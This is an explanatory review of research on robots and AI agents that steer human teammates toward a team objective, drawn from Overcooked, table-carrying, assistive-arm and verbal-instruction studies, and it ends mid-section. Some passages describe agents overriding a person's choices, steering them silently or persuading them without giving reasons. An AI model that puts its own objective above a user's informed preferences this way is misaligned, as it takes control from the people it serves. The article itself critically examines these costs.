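# AI agents and robots that steer human teammates toward better joint performance

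## What it means to steer a teammate instead of adapting to one

Human–machine teaming is the study of people and artificial agents that succeed or fail together at a shared task. The agent may be a robot arm, a self-driving car or a video game character. Most designers make the agent adapt to its partner, meaning that it observes how the partner does the task and picks the actions that work best alongside that. A smaller line of research builds agents that steer. They choose actions to change the partner's behaviour, so that the team does better than it would if the partner carried on as before.

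*Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) gives the example of a person and a robot cooking a meal. The person starts chopping tomatoes for a salad because the tomatoes are within reach, but the robot could make the salad well and is clumsy at plating the main course. An adapting robot would leave the salad to the person and plate the main course badly. To get the person to do the plating instead, a steering robot might set a plate beside them or stand between them and the tomatoes.

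The person in this kitchen plays suboptimally, which here means only that the team does worse on a stated objective than it could if the person acted differently. Someone has to set that objective, and it matters a good deal who sets it.

### The cooking game

Much of the evidence comes from a single game, Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks move around a small grid kitchen. At each time step, a cook takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stand still, or "interact" with the square ahead, which can mean picking up an onion or putting it on a counter. The cooks put three onions in a pot, where they cook for 20 time steps. A cook then puts the soup on a plate and delivers it, which earns the pair 20 points.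 Some later versions add tomatoes.

The original game has five kitchens, each awkward in a different way. In Coordination Ring, the cooks circulate around a loop and collide if they go in opposite directions. A shared direction is a convention, meaning one of several workable ways to coordinate that succeeds only if both partners follow it. Some conventions are better than others. In Counter Circuit, the cooks can carry onions the long way round, or one can pass them to the other across a central counter. Passing is more efficient, but it fails if the other cook never picks the onions up.

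Zhang, Liang and colleagues count over 700 papers that have used Overcooked to study how agents cooperate with partners they have never met (*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, 2026). Nearly all of these papers are about agents adapting to their partners.

### Why training leaves bad habits alone

A policy is a rule that gives a player's next action in every situation. The team reward is the single score that both players are meant to raise. Write $J(\pi_A, \pi_H)$ for the total team reward that the agent's policy $\pi_A$ and the human's policy $\pi_H$ earn together on average. The agent's best reply is then the policy that does best with that particular human:

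$$\pi_A^* = \arg\max_{\pi_A} J(\pi_A, \pi_H)$$

Nobody can write down a person's policy $\pi_H$, and agents learn by trial and error over far more games than any volunteer would play. So designers need a stand-in for $\pi_H$, and the choice of stand-in largely determines whether the agent can learn to steer.

The simplest choice is self-play, in which the agent trains with copies of itself. Self-play produced superhuman Go players, but in a cooperative game the copies settle on their own convention and the agent never encounters another. Carroll and colleagues paired 60 people with one of three agents. Two had trained only with copies of themselves or with other agents in training. The third had trained with a model that imitated recorded human play, and it scored significantly higher. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents relied on one direction of travel and kept bumping into people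 until the people gave way. The agents changed how people behaved, but they had not been trained to do so.

These results are from 2019, and later work has qualified them. According to Zhang and colleagues, Jha and colleagues found in 2025 that self-play across many different kitchens, instead of one, already produces agents that cooperate well with people.

The other standard remedy is a partner population. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 agents by self-play and kept three snapshots of each: untrained, half as good as the finished version, and finished. They froze these snapshots and trained one new agent to score well with partners drawn at random from the collection. The objective is still a best reply, now to an average over the population $\mathcal{P}$:

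$$\pi_A^* = \arg\max_{\pi_A} \mathbb{E}_{\pi' \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[J(\pi_A, \pi')\right]$$

An agent that trains this way learns to identify what sort of partner it has and adapt to it. Zhang and colleagues combined a population of partners with a wide range of kitchens, and their agent outscored five rival methods when 73 people played with each of them. The players also found it less frustrating. With a well-trained artificial partner, the agent drops its onion into the nearest pot and relies on the partner to bring more. If the partner is poorly trained, the agent walks to the other pot and tops that up so that at least one soup gets finished, but it does nothing to improve how the partner plays.

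The reason is that the training partners are frozen. Suppose one of them always carries onions the long way round. Each time the agent tries leaving an onion on the counter for it, the partner walks past and the team loses time. A frozen partner can react to an obstacle or a full pot, but it knows only one way of doing the job, so persistence never helps and the agent learns by trial and error not to persist. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) write in *ConventionPlay* that the resulting agent "defers unconditionally to its partner's convention, however sub-optimal". Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, also worry that varied partners alone produce a robust but static generalist. Training on human recordings has the same problem. Carroll and colleagues noted that their human-trained agent could not take advantage of people's ability to adapt, because the imitation model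 it had trained with never adapted.

The idea of a best reply is therefore compatible with steering, because when a partner can change, the best reply may well be to influence how they act.

### What counts as influence

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, offer a formal definition. Start with a robot that follows some initial policy and a person who follows a baseline policy. A new robot policy is influential if it meets two conditions:

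- the robot's expected total reward is higher than under its initial policy;
- the person follows a policy different from their baseline.

Steering a teammate means improving joint performance by changing how the person behaves. A robot that scores higher only by doing its own part better is therefore not steering, and neither is one that startles people into new behaviour without any benefit.

Neither includes the person's own interest. In driving experiments by the same team, an autonomous car earned reward for slowing down the human driver, while the driver earned points for making progress along the road. Every driver who yielded counted as a success under the definition, even though yielding hurt the score shown on the driver's screen.

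This conflict can remain even when the machine and the person share one reward, because the person may want things that the score leaves out. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes an Overcooked kitchen where tomatoes are far away and onion soup is the efficient choice. A person who dislikes onions fetches tomatoes anyway. An agent trained with the usual population method ignores this, adds onions, and ruins the soup. Yu and colleagues conclude that a helpful agent should go along with the tomatoes even though they score less. Hong and colleagues, working in almost the same game, doubled the reward for all-tomato soup in one kitchen and treated people who kept reaching for onions as partners to steer. In both cases a person keeps fetching the lower-scoring ingredient. An agent cannot tell from that behaviour alone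 whether it is a taste or a mistake, and the designers decided which to treat it as when they chose the objective.

### When insisting pays

Even with the right objective, steering lowers the team's earnings at first, and a small example shows by how much. Two partners repeat a task. They earn 10 a round if both use the good method, 6 if both use the familiar method, and nothing if their methods differ. The person begins with the familiar method and, after each mismatched round, switches permanently to the good one with probability $p$, the person's adaptability.

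An agent that adapts earns $6N$ over $N$ rounds. An agent that insists on the good method earns nothing until the person switches and 10 a round from then on. The chance that the person has still not switched by round $t$ is $(1-p)^{t-1}$, so the expected total from insisting is

$$10N - \frac{10}{p}\left(1-(1-p)^N\right)$$

| Rounds | Adapting | Insisting, p = 0.5 | Insisting, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
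| 5 | 30 | 30.6 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 60 | 80.0 | 34.9 |
| 23 | 138 | 210.0 | 138.9 |
| 40 | 240 | 380.0 | 301.5 |

With $p = 0.5$, insisting comes out ahead from 5 rounds on, and with $p = 0.1$, from 23 rounds on. The wait lasts $1/p$ rounds on average and loses 10 points in each, while the better method gains 4 points a round over the habit. Insisting therefore breaks even at around $2.5/p$ rounds, or never if $p$ is zero.

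Comparing averages also makes insisting look somewhat better than it is. At 23 rounds and $p = 0.1$ the two plans have about the same average score, but about one insisting team in ten would finish with no points, whereas the adapting team is certain to score 138. The example assumes that the agent knows $p$, but a real agent has to infer it from how the partner responds, as a table-carrying robot did in one early experiment.

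The idea of steering a teammate is older than the current methods. Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein (2009), in *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team*, considered two software agents that share every payoff, one of which always plays the best reply to the other's last move. In one example, the pair has settled on a joint action worth 25 a round, and another joint action is worth 40. The leading agent can jump straight to its half of the better pair, which earns 0 for one round while the teammate catches up. Or it can go through an intermediate action and earn 10 and then 33 before reaching 40. Counting the opening round at 25, the jump falls 55 short of earning 40 throughout and the gradual route falls 52 short, so the gradual route is better. The jump can be better if the teammate replies to the leading agent's last three moves, because each intermediate step then takes several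 rounds to have any effect.

Stone and colleagues also showed that if the teammate never adapts, the leader can do no better than accept the 25. Their method requires certainty about the teammate's rule and a game long enough to recover the early losses. Leading a larger team is harder still. In *Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings with Multiple Teammates*, Agmon and Stone (2012) showed that with several teammates the best joint action may be out of reach, in which case the leader should aim for the best repeating cycle of actions it can bring about.

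Sriraman and colleagues have since had agents learn this kind of leadership instead of computing it. Their training population mixes partners that know one convention with partners that can follow several but not all, so an agent has to find out which kind it is facing. In a 20-round matching game with a partner fixed on the least valuable convention, the agent tried for a better one for three to six rounds before giving in, while most rival agents gave in within one to three. Across their three test games, when conventions differed in value, this probing reduced the reward by up to 5% with rigid partners and raised it by 10–50% with adaptable ones. The gains were larger than the losses, but all the partners were simulated. People may be less willing to switch than programs trained to do so, and they can get annoyed.

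### What a study has to measure

Steering fails if it doesn't raise the team's score, but a good score is weak evidence about how the pair worked together. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) paired leading Overcooked agents with people and counted how often one player's action set up something the other then used, such as an onion left on a counter that ended up in a delivered soup. Teams could score well with very little of this, so a good score may only mean that the person made up for an idle partner.

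A study of steering must therefore also show that the person changed, by comparing their behaviour with what they did before or with what similar people do with an agent that only adapts. People improve with practice whoever they play with, so Sagheb and colleagues had their drivers practise on empty roads until they reached expert scores. It also matters how the person changed. In the cramped kitchen of the 2019 experiments, people learned to keep out of the way of agents that would take only one particular path to the serving area. This improved the score, but it was an adjustment to the agents' inflexibility.

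The last thing to measure is what the person thought of working with the agent. Researchers have often written their own questions for this, which makes studies hard to compare. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two standard questionnaires and tested them in three studies with 409 people. One measures how cooperative the partner seemed during a task, and the other measures whether the pair felt like a team. The first is based partly on whether the partner makes its intentions plain and stays open to direction. An agent that steers silently, by blocking a path or leaving a plate in the right place, could plausibly score lower on both questionnaires while the team's task score goes up.

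## A table-carrying robot that insists or gives way

In *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (2016), Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues built a planner that lets a robot estimate a new partner's adaptability while they work together.

In one example, a person and a robot carry a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that the robot faces either the door or back into the room. Facing the door is better because the robot's forward-pointing sensor can then detect the exit. The person doesn't know this and may well turn the table the other way. If the two push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

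A robot that only adapts would go along with the person and leave the room unable to see the door. A robot that never gives way would eventually get the better position, but the person might distrust it or stop using it. The planner is meant to make the robot insist if the person will switch and give way otherwise.

### A partner with a short memory

To plan this way, the robot needs a model of how people react to disagreement. Nikolaidis and colleagues call theirs the bounded-memory adaptation model. It divides behaviour into modes, where a mode is one complete way of doing the task. The table task has two, one for each direction of turning. At each step the person follows a mode $m_H$ and sees the robot following a mode $m_R$. If the modes differ, the person's next mode $m_H'$ is the robot's with probability $\alpha$:

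$$P(m_H') = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } m_H' = m_R \\ 1-\alpha & \text{if } m_H' = m_H \end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the person's adaptability, the same quantity as $p$ in the matching example above. It ranges from 0, for someone who never switches, to 1, for someone who switches at the first opportunity.

The memory is bounded because the model assumes that people react only to the last $k$ steps. The idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who proposed that people often lack the time and mental capacity for perfectly rational decisions. Limiting the memory also keeps planning manageable, since the number of situations the robot must consider grows exponentially with $k$.

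The choice of $k$ mattered. In a pilot with 30 people and $k = 1$, the person and the robot kept switching direction at the same time in 23% of the runs, like two pedestrians trying to pass each other on a narrow pavement. Suppose the person starts anticlockwise and the robot clockwise. After a further clash, both give way at the same moment, so they still turn in opposite directions. The person then goes back to anticlockwise. With one step of memory, the robot compares this only with its own last move, which was also anticlockwise, and infers that the person has followed its lead. Its estimate of the person's adaptability rises when it should fall, and it keeps insisting. With $k = 3$, the planner recognises that the person has returned to their original direction. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore used three steps in their main experiment with the table.

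### What a refusal tells the robot

The robot plans using a mixed-observability Markov decision process. In any Markov decision process, the current state and the actions taken determine the probability of each possible next state, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. "Mixed observability" means the robot can see part of the state but not the rest. It keeps a probability distribution, called a belief, over only the hidden part, which takes much less computation than a belief over the whole state.

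In the table task, the robot can see the table's angle and the modes both partners followed in the last three steps, which gives 734 combinations. The hidden variable $\alpha$ can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so there are 3,670 states in all. A solver computes an approximately optimal policy beforehand. During the task, the robot looks up the best action for its current belief about $\alpha$, observes what the person does, and updates the belief.

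The update is Bayes' rule. Suppose the person has seen which way the robot is turning and still turns the other way. A person with adaptability $\alpha$ refuses like this with probability $1-\alpha$, so the old belief $b$ becomes

$$b'(\alpha) = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,b(\alpha)}{\sum_{x}(1-x)\,b(x)}$$

where $x$ runs over the five possible values. Starting from equal probabilities, the belief changes as follows:

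| | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| After one refusal | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| After two | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.17 |
| After three | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.12 |

If the person instead switches at the first opportunity, the mean rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The first clash doesn't count as a refusal because the person hasn't yet seen what the robot is doing.

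The mean, $\bar\alpha$, is also the robot's estimate of the chance that the person will switch at the next step. Whether to go on insisting depends on this chance and on the cost of delay. The robot earns its reward only when the table reaches one of the two final positions, and the reward shrinks with every step it takes to get there. For illustration, let the better position be worth 11 and the familiar one 10, and let each wasted step cost 3% of the reward. Giving way now is worth 10. Insisting for one more step is worth 11 if the person switches and 9.7 if they don't, since the robot then gives way a step later:

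$$11\bar\alpha + 9.7(1-\bar\alpha) = 9.7 + 1.3\bar\alpha$$

This is more than 10 as long as $\bar\alpha$ is above 0.23. Insisting is worth 10.35 before any refusal, 10.03 after one, which is still slightly better than giving way, and 9.92 after two. So the robot keeps insisting after the first refusal and gives way after the second. Further refusals would only lower the estimate, so the robot would gain nothing by waiting. The published robot behaved similarly, giving way after two steps with a simulated partner who never switched.

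The planner also accounts for what an action will reveal about the person. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, point out that in a multi-stage task, the robot might disagree at a stage where disagreement does little harm, to learn how the person reacts before a stage where it would do much more. It could do this even when the person is already doing the right thing.

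### The 69-person experiment

The team tested the planner online with 69 people recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs. Participants first chose a final position for the table. The researchers started the table at a slight angle that made the worse position look closer, and they dropped anyone who still chose the better one, because the robot had no need to change their minds. Participants then clicked buttons to turn the table. When the robot's action matched theirs, they saw a video of the table turning. Otherwise, they saw a message that they had tried to turn it in a different direction from the robot.

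Each participant worked with one of three robots:

- The fixed robot always turned towards the better position, so the task could end only when the person complied.
- The mutually adaptive robot used the planner.
- The cross-trained robot learned the person's preference. After a first attempt, the two swapped roles so that the person could demonstrate the robot's part, and then they did the task again. Human teams swap jobs in this way to learn what to expect of one another.

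With the planner, 13 of 23 people (57%) ended up turning the table the robot's way, compared with 6 of 23 (26%) after cross-training. The difference was significant on the chi-squared test that Nikolaidis and colleagues used (p = 0.036), though an exact test on the same counts gives about 0.07. The six people in the cross-training group changed direction even though their robot was designed to learn their preference.

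Everyone who worked with the fixed robot ended in the better position, so the case for the planning robot rests on how people felt about it. People rated the planning robot as more trustworthy than the fixed one, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.048), and their ratings of satisfaction and collaboration did not differ significantly. Another test was whether the planning robot's ratings were no more than half a point below the cross-trained robot's on a five-point scale. After a correction for multiple tests, the results supported this for trustworthiness, the quality of the robot's actions and the quality of collaboration, but not for satisfaction or the robot's intelligence.

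In written comments, some people who had refused to switch called the fixed robot "stubborn", and about a fifth of its partners thought it was badly designed or programmed. About a quarter of the planner's partners said it had adapted to them. People who had switched often invented a reason for the robot's behaviour, such as that it couldn't move backwards. A few guessed that it needed to face the door. The robot never explained its behaviour in these experiments, although the group later added speech to the model.

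The experiment recorded which way people turned a table on a screen. Nobody carried a real table through a door, so it did not measure how much a clear view of the exit helps.

### When only the robot moves things

In the table task, the robot has a reason to give way because the table doesn't move until the partners agree. An assistive robot arm, which might help someone with limited use of their own arms, has no such reason. The person directs it with a joystick, but only the robot moves anything. A planner that maximised the value of the final result would ignore the joystick and pursue the goal it rated highest.

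In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) therefore added a penalty for disagreement. In their task, the robot arm had to clear two bottles off a table. Picking up the better bottle first earned 11 points, picking up the other first earned 10, and each step of disagreement subtracted 0.32. Leaving aside discounting, three steps of disagreement subtracted 0.96, nearly all of the extra point. The robot therefore does better to give way early to a stubborn partner, but with an adaptable one the disagreement should end soon enough that insisting on the better bottle still gives a higher total.

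The planner had more to infer than in the table task, because joystick movements are noisy and pushing forward could be the start of a move towards either bottle. The robot therefore kept a joint belief over the person's adaptability and the bottle they were aiming for. It also modelled what the person would infer about the arm, and scaled the penalty by the probability that the person would think the arm was heading for the other bottle. If the arm's movement was equally consistent with both bottles, the penalty was only 0.16, so the robot lost little by moving straight ahead while it waited to see what the person did.

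The time the robot took to judge its partner could also decide the outcome. In simulations, some partners who would never have switched began by pushing forward. By the time the robot worked out that they were stubborn, the arm was already close to the robot's preferred bottle and carried on towards it.

The study with people had 51 participants, each in one of three conditions. Participants chose a bottle, and the researchers then designated the other one as better. In the no-adaptation condition, the arm always went for the better bottle. In the one-way condition, it helped the person reach whichever bottle they seemed to want. In the mutual-adaptation condition, it used the planner. Everyone did the task three times.

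With the planner, 9 of 16 people were guiding the arm to the other bottle by the third attempt, and 12 of 16 did so at least once. Only one of those who switched gave a reason unrelated to the robot. In the one-way condition, only 2 of 17 changed bottles, so the arm's behaviour fairly clearly caused the switching.

The average reward was highest with no adaptation, lower with the planner and lowest with one-way adaptation. People trusted the robot significantly more with the planner (an average of 3.94 out of 5) than when it ignored them (p = 0.010), and they also rated its collaboration higher. Trust ratings were highest with one-way adaptation, but not significantly higher than with the planner. With only 16 or 17 people in each group, a modest loss of trust could easily have gone undetected.

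The reward scores also need careful interpretation, because the researchers set the one-point gap between the worst and best scores. The arm that ignored people scored 11 every time by definition. The study measured how many people changed their minds. How much a team would gain from this depends on the real difference between the bottles, such as whether one is too heavy for the arm to grasp safely.

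The size of the penalty determines how the planner balances performance against trust. Without a penalty, the planner behaves the same as the arm that ignores people. If it treats everyone as unadaptable and both bottles as equally good, it behaves the same as the arm that always follows them. The designers used the figure of 0.32 as a stand-in for trust, which is not part of the calculation. A different figure would have made the robot more or less insistent.

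The questionnaires may also have missed a reduced sense of control. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), a later experiment on robotic arms that combine a person's commands with automatic control, found that more robot autonomy improved performance but made people feel less in control. Someone could feel this way and still trust an arm to pick the right bottle.

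### If the robot is wrong about the goal

Both planners start with a list of possible goals and a value for each. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, justify this by saying that robots increasingly have information that people lack. The view from the robot's sensor is one example. But people also know things that robots don't, and the planner cannot learn from them that its values are wrong. It treats a refusal as a sign of low adaptability, whether the person is stubborn or has noticed a loose table leg.

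Suppose, in the earlier example, that the robot values its preferred position at 11 when it is really worth 9. A fully adaptable person follows at once, and the team earns 9. With a person who never switches, the robot gives way after two refusals, and the team earns about 9.4 even after the delay. The more willing people are to follow the robot, the more often the team acts on its mistake.

The experiments suggest that people would follow a robot that had no good reason for its choice. In a separate test of the planner, Nikolaidis and colleagues asked 65 people to pass a robot in a corridor. Participants said which side they preferred, and the robot then aimed for that side only to create a conflict. Even so, 48% moved over, not far below the rate in the table task. In another study, with 43 people, those who began with more trust in the robot and less confidence in themselves were more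 likely to switch. Such people may be the least likely to resist when the robot is wrong. A planner that accounts for uncertainty about the goal could treat their objections as evidence about it.

### Whether adaptability is a fixed trait

The planner also assumes that $\alpha$ stays the same throughout the task. The 43-person study tested how stable it is. Participants did the table task twice, then did it twice more after the researchers reset the robot's belief to its starting values. Nikolaidis and colleagues expected people to trust the robot more if it gave way, and to be readier to follow it as a result. Those who had refused to switch did trust the robot significantly more afterwards, but only 3 of these 23 people switched in the second part. All 20 who had switched the first time kept to the robot's way. The share following the robot rose from 47% to 53%, which is not a significant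 change.

Willingness to switch looks less like a stable trait when the task changes. In a further study, 58 people did the table task and then met the robot in the corridor. Of those who had refused to switch in the table task, 79% refused again in the corridor, while only half of those who had switched did so again. Behaviour in the first task explained about 12% of the variation in the second.

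Participants' explanations suggest why the refusers were so consistent. Several said they expected the robot to give way again because it had done so with the table. One wrote that they knew the robot would work it out eventually, "so I stood my ground." People who had switched had never seen the robot give way, so they had less basis for predicting what it would do. Some of them refused in the corridor because they felt they were already on the correct side, the right, a reason based on walking conventions and not on the robot.

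The trait that the planner estimates is therefore partly the person's expectation about the robot, which the robot's own behaviour creates. Giving way keeps the person's trust but makes them harder to steer in later tasks. The planner ignores this effect because its calculations end with the current task. Sagheb and colleagues found a similar limit in other methods that assume people always respond to a robot in the same way. Those methods influenced people for a handful of interactions, then failed as people adapted.

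### Inferring partner types since 2025

Recent systems no longer need a designer to list the ways a partner might behave. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) started with recordings of many artificial agents playing Overcooked. They trained a neural network to compress each player's behaviour into a short code and predict the player's next actions from it. They sorted the codes into clusters, each representing a type of partner, and trained an agent to work with every type. When this agent meets a stranger, it uses each cluster to predict the stranger's next action and gives less weight to the clusters that produce poor predictions.

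Li and colleagues' method also lets the agent revise its estimate of its partner. In the table robot's update, a single refusal reduces the probability of $\alpha = 1$ to zero, and no later evidence can raise it again. Li and colleagues' agent redistributes a small fraction of the total weight evenly among all the clusters at every step. With five clusters and a fraction of 5%, for example, no cluster would ever fall below 1%. When the researchers swapped the partner halfway through a game, a version without this feature kept its old estimate and scored lower. In a test with 119 people, the full agent achieved higher team scores than two rivals.

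But these types describe only what a partner does. They leave out how the partner would react to disagreement, which the table robot used to decide when to insist. The agent infers a type and plays the best reply to it, as does the agent in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026). Li and colleagues, who include Nikolaidis, list influencing partners towards better strategies as future work.

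Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, restored the partner's reaction by training in stages. They first trained partners to adapt to a range of fixed agents, then froze these partners and trained a new agent with them. In an Overcooked game where both cooks must settle on the same one of three recipes, the partners had learned to wait and see what the other cook was making. The new agent learned to commit first, which it did in about 80% of games, and the partner then took up its recipe 84% of the time. In a version where each partner could make only some of the recipes, the agent would pick up one ingredient and hold it to see how the partner responded. The table robot gathers information in much the same way, but this agent learned to do so without a formula for adaptability.

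With 25 people, it completed 79.6% of dishes, compared with 52.0% for the strongest alternative, and people rated it as more adaptive. But a completed dish doesn't show who followed whom, and the aim was to agree on a recipe, not to move people from a worse recipe to a better one.

*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) also directly addresses the problem of people learning that a robot gives way. It replaced the single fixed trait with two hidden quantities that change at different speeds. One is the person's current strategy, such as whether a driver puts progress or safety first. The other is the person's gradually changing belief about whether the robot is assertive or likely to yield, which shapes the strategy. The planner can therefore account for the future disadvantage of seeming too willing to yield. A setting, $\beta$, adjusts the balance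 between trust and influence, from 0, where only trust counts, to 1, where only influence does. The trust term measures how predictable the robot is, so it is still only a stand-in for trust. But in repeated lane merges, the controller performed about as well as earlier ones that kept their influence by being unpredictable, and people trusted it significantly more.

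## Telling a partner what to do, or showing them

The table-carrying robot could push or give way, but it could not tell its partner about the door. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) extended the planner so that the robot could also speak. The researchers wrote two kinds of sentence for it: an instruction, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise," and a claim about the robot itself, "I think I know the best way of doing the task."

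### Compliance as a second trait

People may respond differently to an instruction than to a push, so the new model gives each person a second hidden trait besides their adaptability, $\alpha$. This trait, compliance ($c$), is the probability that they switch after an instruction. The robot tracks whether its last move was a push or an instruction, because the person's response is evidence only about the matching trait. If someone resists a push, the robot lowers its estimate of their adaptability but not of their compliance, so it may still be worth giving them an instruction.

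The team set the robot's starting probabilities by first measuring both traits in the online table task, rather than using equal probabilities again. For each person, they divided the number of switches by the number of disagreements or instructions. Most people switched at the first instruction, so the robot starts by expecting instructions to work better than pushes.

It doesn't follow that the robot should speak straight away, because a sentence takes up a whole time step in which the table stays still. In the team's simulations, the better final position was worth 20 and the other 15, and each step of delay cut the reward by 10%. Leaving aside the time needed to turn the table, a robot that has just clashed with its partner has these options, where $\bar\alpha$ and $\bar c$ are its current estimates of the two traits:

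| | If the person switches | If they refuse | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give way now | – | – | 15 |
| Push once more, then give way | 20 | 13.5 | $13.5 + 6.5\bar\alpha$ |
| Give an instruction, then give way | 18 | 12.15 | $12.15 + 5.85\bar c$ |

Suppose $\bar c$ is 0.9, so an instruction is worth 17.4. If $\bar\alpha$ is 0.5, the robot does better by pushing first and speaking only if that fails, which is worth 17.8. After one refusal, $\bar\alpha$ drops to 0.25. Pushing again and then giving way is worth only 15.1, so the robot should now speak.

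The published planner behaved much the same way with simulated partners. One partner followed the robot's push, so the robot never spoke. Another resisted the push but then followed the robot's spoken instruction. A third refused both, and the robot gave way.

The claim doesn't tell the person which way to turn, so the planner treats it differently, as something that can change how adaptable the person is. In an experiment to measure that change, people did the task twice, and the robot made the claim at the start of the second round. People who had been at least moderately adaptable became very adaptable, but some of those who had resisted the robot in the first round continued to resist.

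### The 151-person experiment

Nikolaidis and colleagues then ran an experiment with 151 people, again using online videos of the table. Each person worked with one of three robots. With the silent robot, 60% of people switched to the better position. With the robot that could make the claim, 79% switched, and with the one that could give instructions, everyone did.

The three rates differed significantly ($\chi^2$ = 23.1, p < 0.001). After correction for multiple comparisons, the instructing robot did better than both the silent one (p < 0.001) and the one that made the claim (p = 0.003). The latter two did not differ significantly, but with roughly 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement from the claim.

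The 100% includes some people who switched after the first clash and never heard the robot speak. The speaking robots also made another attempt at a point where the silent one might have given way, so the extra chance to switch may explain part of the gain. Complying was also easy, since people only had to click a different button. Someone holding one end of a real table might be less willing to reverse.

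Participants also rated the robot's trustworthiness on a five-point scale. Ratings for the instructing robot and the silent robot were equivalent, defined as within half a point of each other. The test did not establish equivalence for the robot that made the claim, and Nikolaidis and colleagues concluded that it had failed to retain people's trust. The test doesn't support that conclusion, because failing to show that two ratings are equivalent doesn't show that one is lower.

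The written comments are better evidence that the claim caused trouble. One person who heard it wrote that the robot "thinks that he knows better than me", and another wondered whether someone had programmed it to oppose them. People who heard instructions tended to assume the robot had a good reason, for example that "it wanted to see the doorway", although one thought it wanted to be in control.

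### A claim is a poor substitute for a reason

The team suspected that "I think" had made the robot sound unsure, so they tested "I know the best way of doing the task" with 52 more people. This time 90% switched, which was not significantly more than the earlier 79%, and trust ratings were similar. The team did not report a comparison with the silent robot's 60%. That difference would probably have been significant, although the follow-up group was not part of the original experiment. The blunter claim may therefore have changed what people did without convincing them. One participant wrote that "the robot was wrong, which made me not trust it."

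Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that participants had no way to check the robot's claim that it knew best. They contrast this with a 2015 driving experiment by Koo and colleagues, in which drivers did better when the car gave a reason for its behaviour, such as an obstacle ahead, which a driver can see. Some participants may also have found the robot's claim rude.

In the 2018 journal version of *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues tested a more informative sentence, "I need to be able to see the door with my forward-facing camera." People who worked with this robot were significantly more likely to switch. The first claim was probably weaker because it gave no actual reason. But the researchers had to write the better sentence themselves, because the planner has only a number for each final position. Turning that number into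 an explanation is a separate problem.

### When the best advice does harm

A person who ignores the table robot loses a little time, but the table stays where it was. In other tasks, following only part of a plan can leave a person worse off than following none of it.

*Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows this with a task with two choices. A user can take a safe option worth 0.5 points, or go on to a second choice where one button wins a point and the other loses one. Left alone, the user takes the safe option. If they reached the second choice, they would press a button at random. The best plan is to go on and press the winning button, so an assistant that considers only the task suggests both steps. The user accepts each suggestion with probability $c$ and otherwise does what they would have done without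 it.

Without help, 160 such users with $c = 0.25$ earn 80 points in total. With the assistant, 120 of them still take the safe option and earn 60 points. The other 40 go on to the second choice, where 10 accept the next suggestion and win a point each. The remaining 30 guess, so on average half win a point and half lose one. The total is 70 points, 10 fewer than without the assistant.

In general, a user who reaches the second choice earns $c$ points on average, so the expected score per user is

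$$0.5(1-c) + c^2$$

This is more than 0.5 only if $c$ is above 0.5. When $c$ is lower, the assistant should recommend the safe option, even though it isn't the best way to do the task.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, had already proved a more general result. For any probability of compliance between 0 and 1, there is a task in which advice that is perfect for someone who always follows it is worse than no advice for someone who follows it with that probability. The loss can be arbitrarily large if the task is long enough.

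People often reject advice at work. In one field experiment, merchants overrode a tool's recommendations 71% of the time, and profitability fell by about 6%. But overriding raised profits on products whose sales were growing, perhaps because the tool had little past data on them. In a separate study in Alibaba's warehouses, researchers changed the recommended box size for orders where workers seemed likely to reject the original recommendation. Rejections fell by 19% and packing time by 4.5%.

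To advise a stranger well, an assistant has to estimate both how often they accept suggestions and what they do when they refuse. Dieckow and Murena's assistant updates both estimates after every move, allowing for the possibility that a person who made the suggested move would have made it anyway. In simulated navigation tasks where users accepted at most 30% of suggestions, this assistant significantly outperformed one that always recommended the best move. In a separate test, performance suffered most when the assistant greatly overestimated a user's willingness to accept advice.

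Dieckow and Murena also simulated users who became less willing to accept advice over time, and gave the assistant the option of staying silent. The assistant learned to save its suggestions for the moments that mattered most. They have not yet tested the method with people, but Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, warn that people can disengage when they get too much help or help they don't need.

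### A coach that decides when to interrupt

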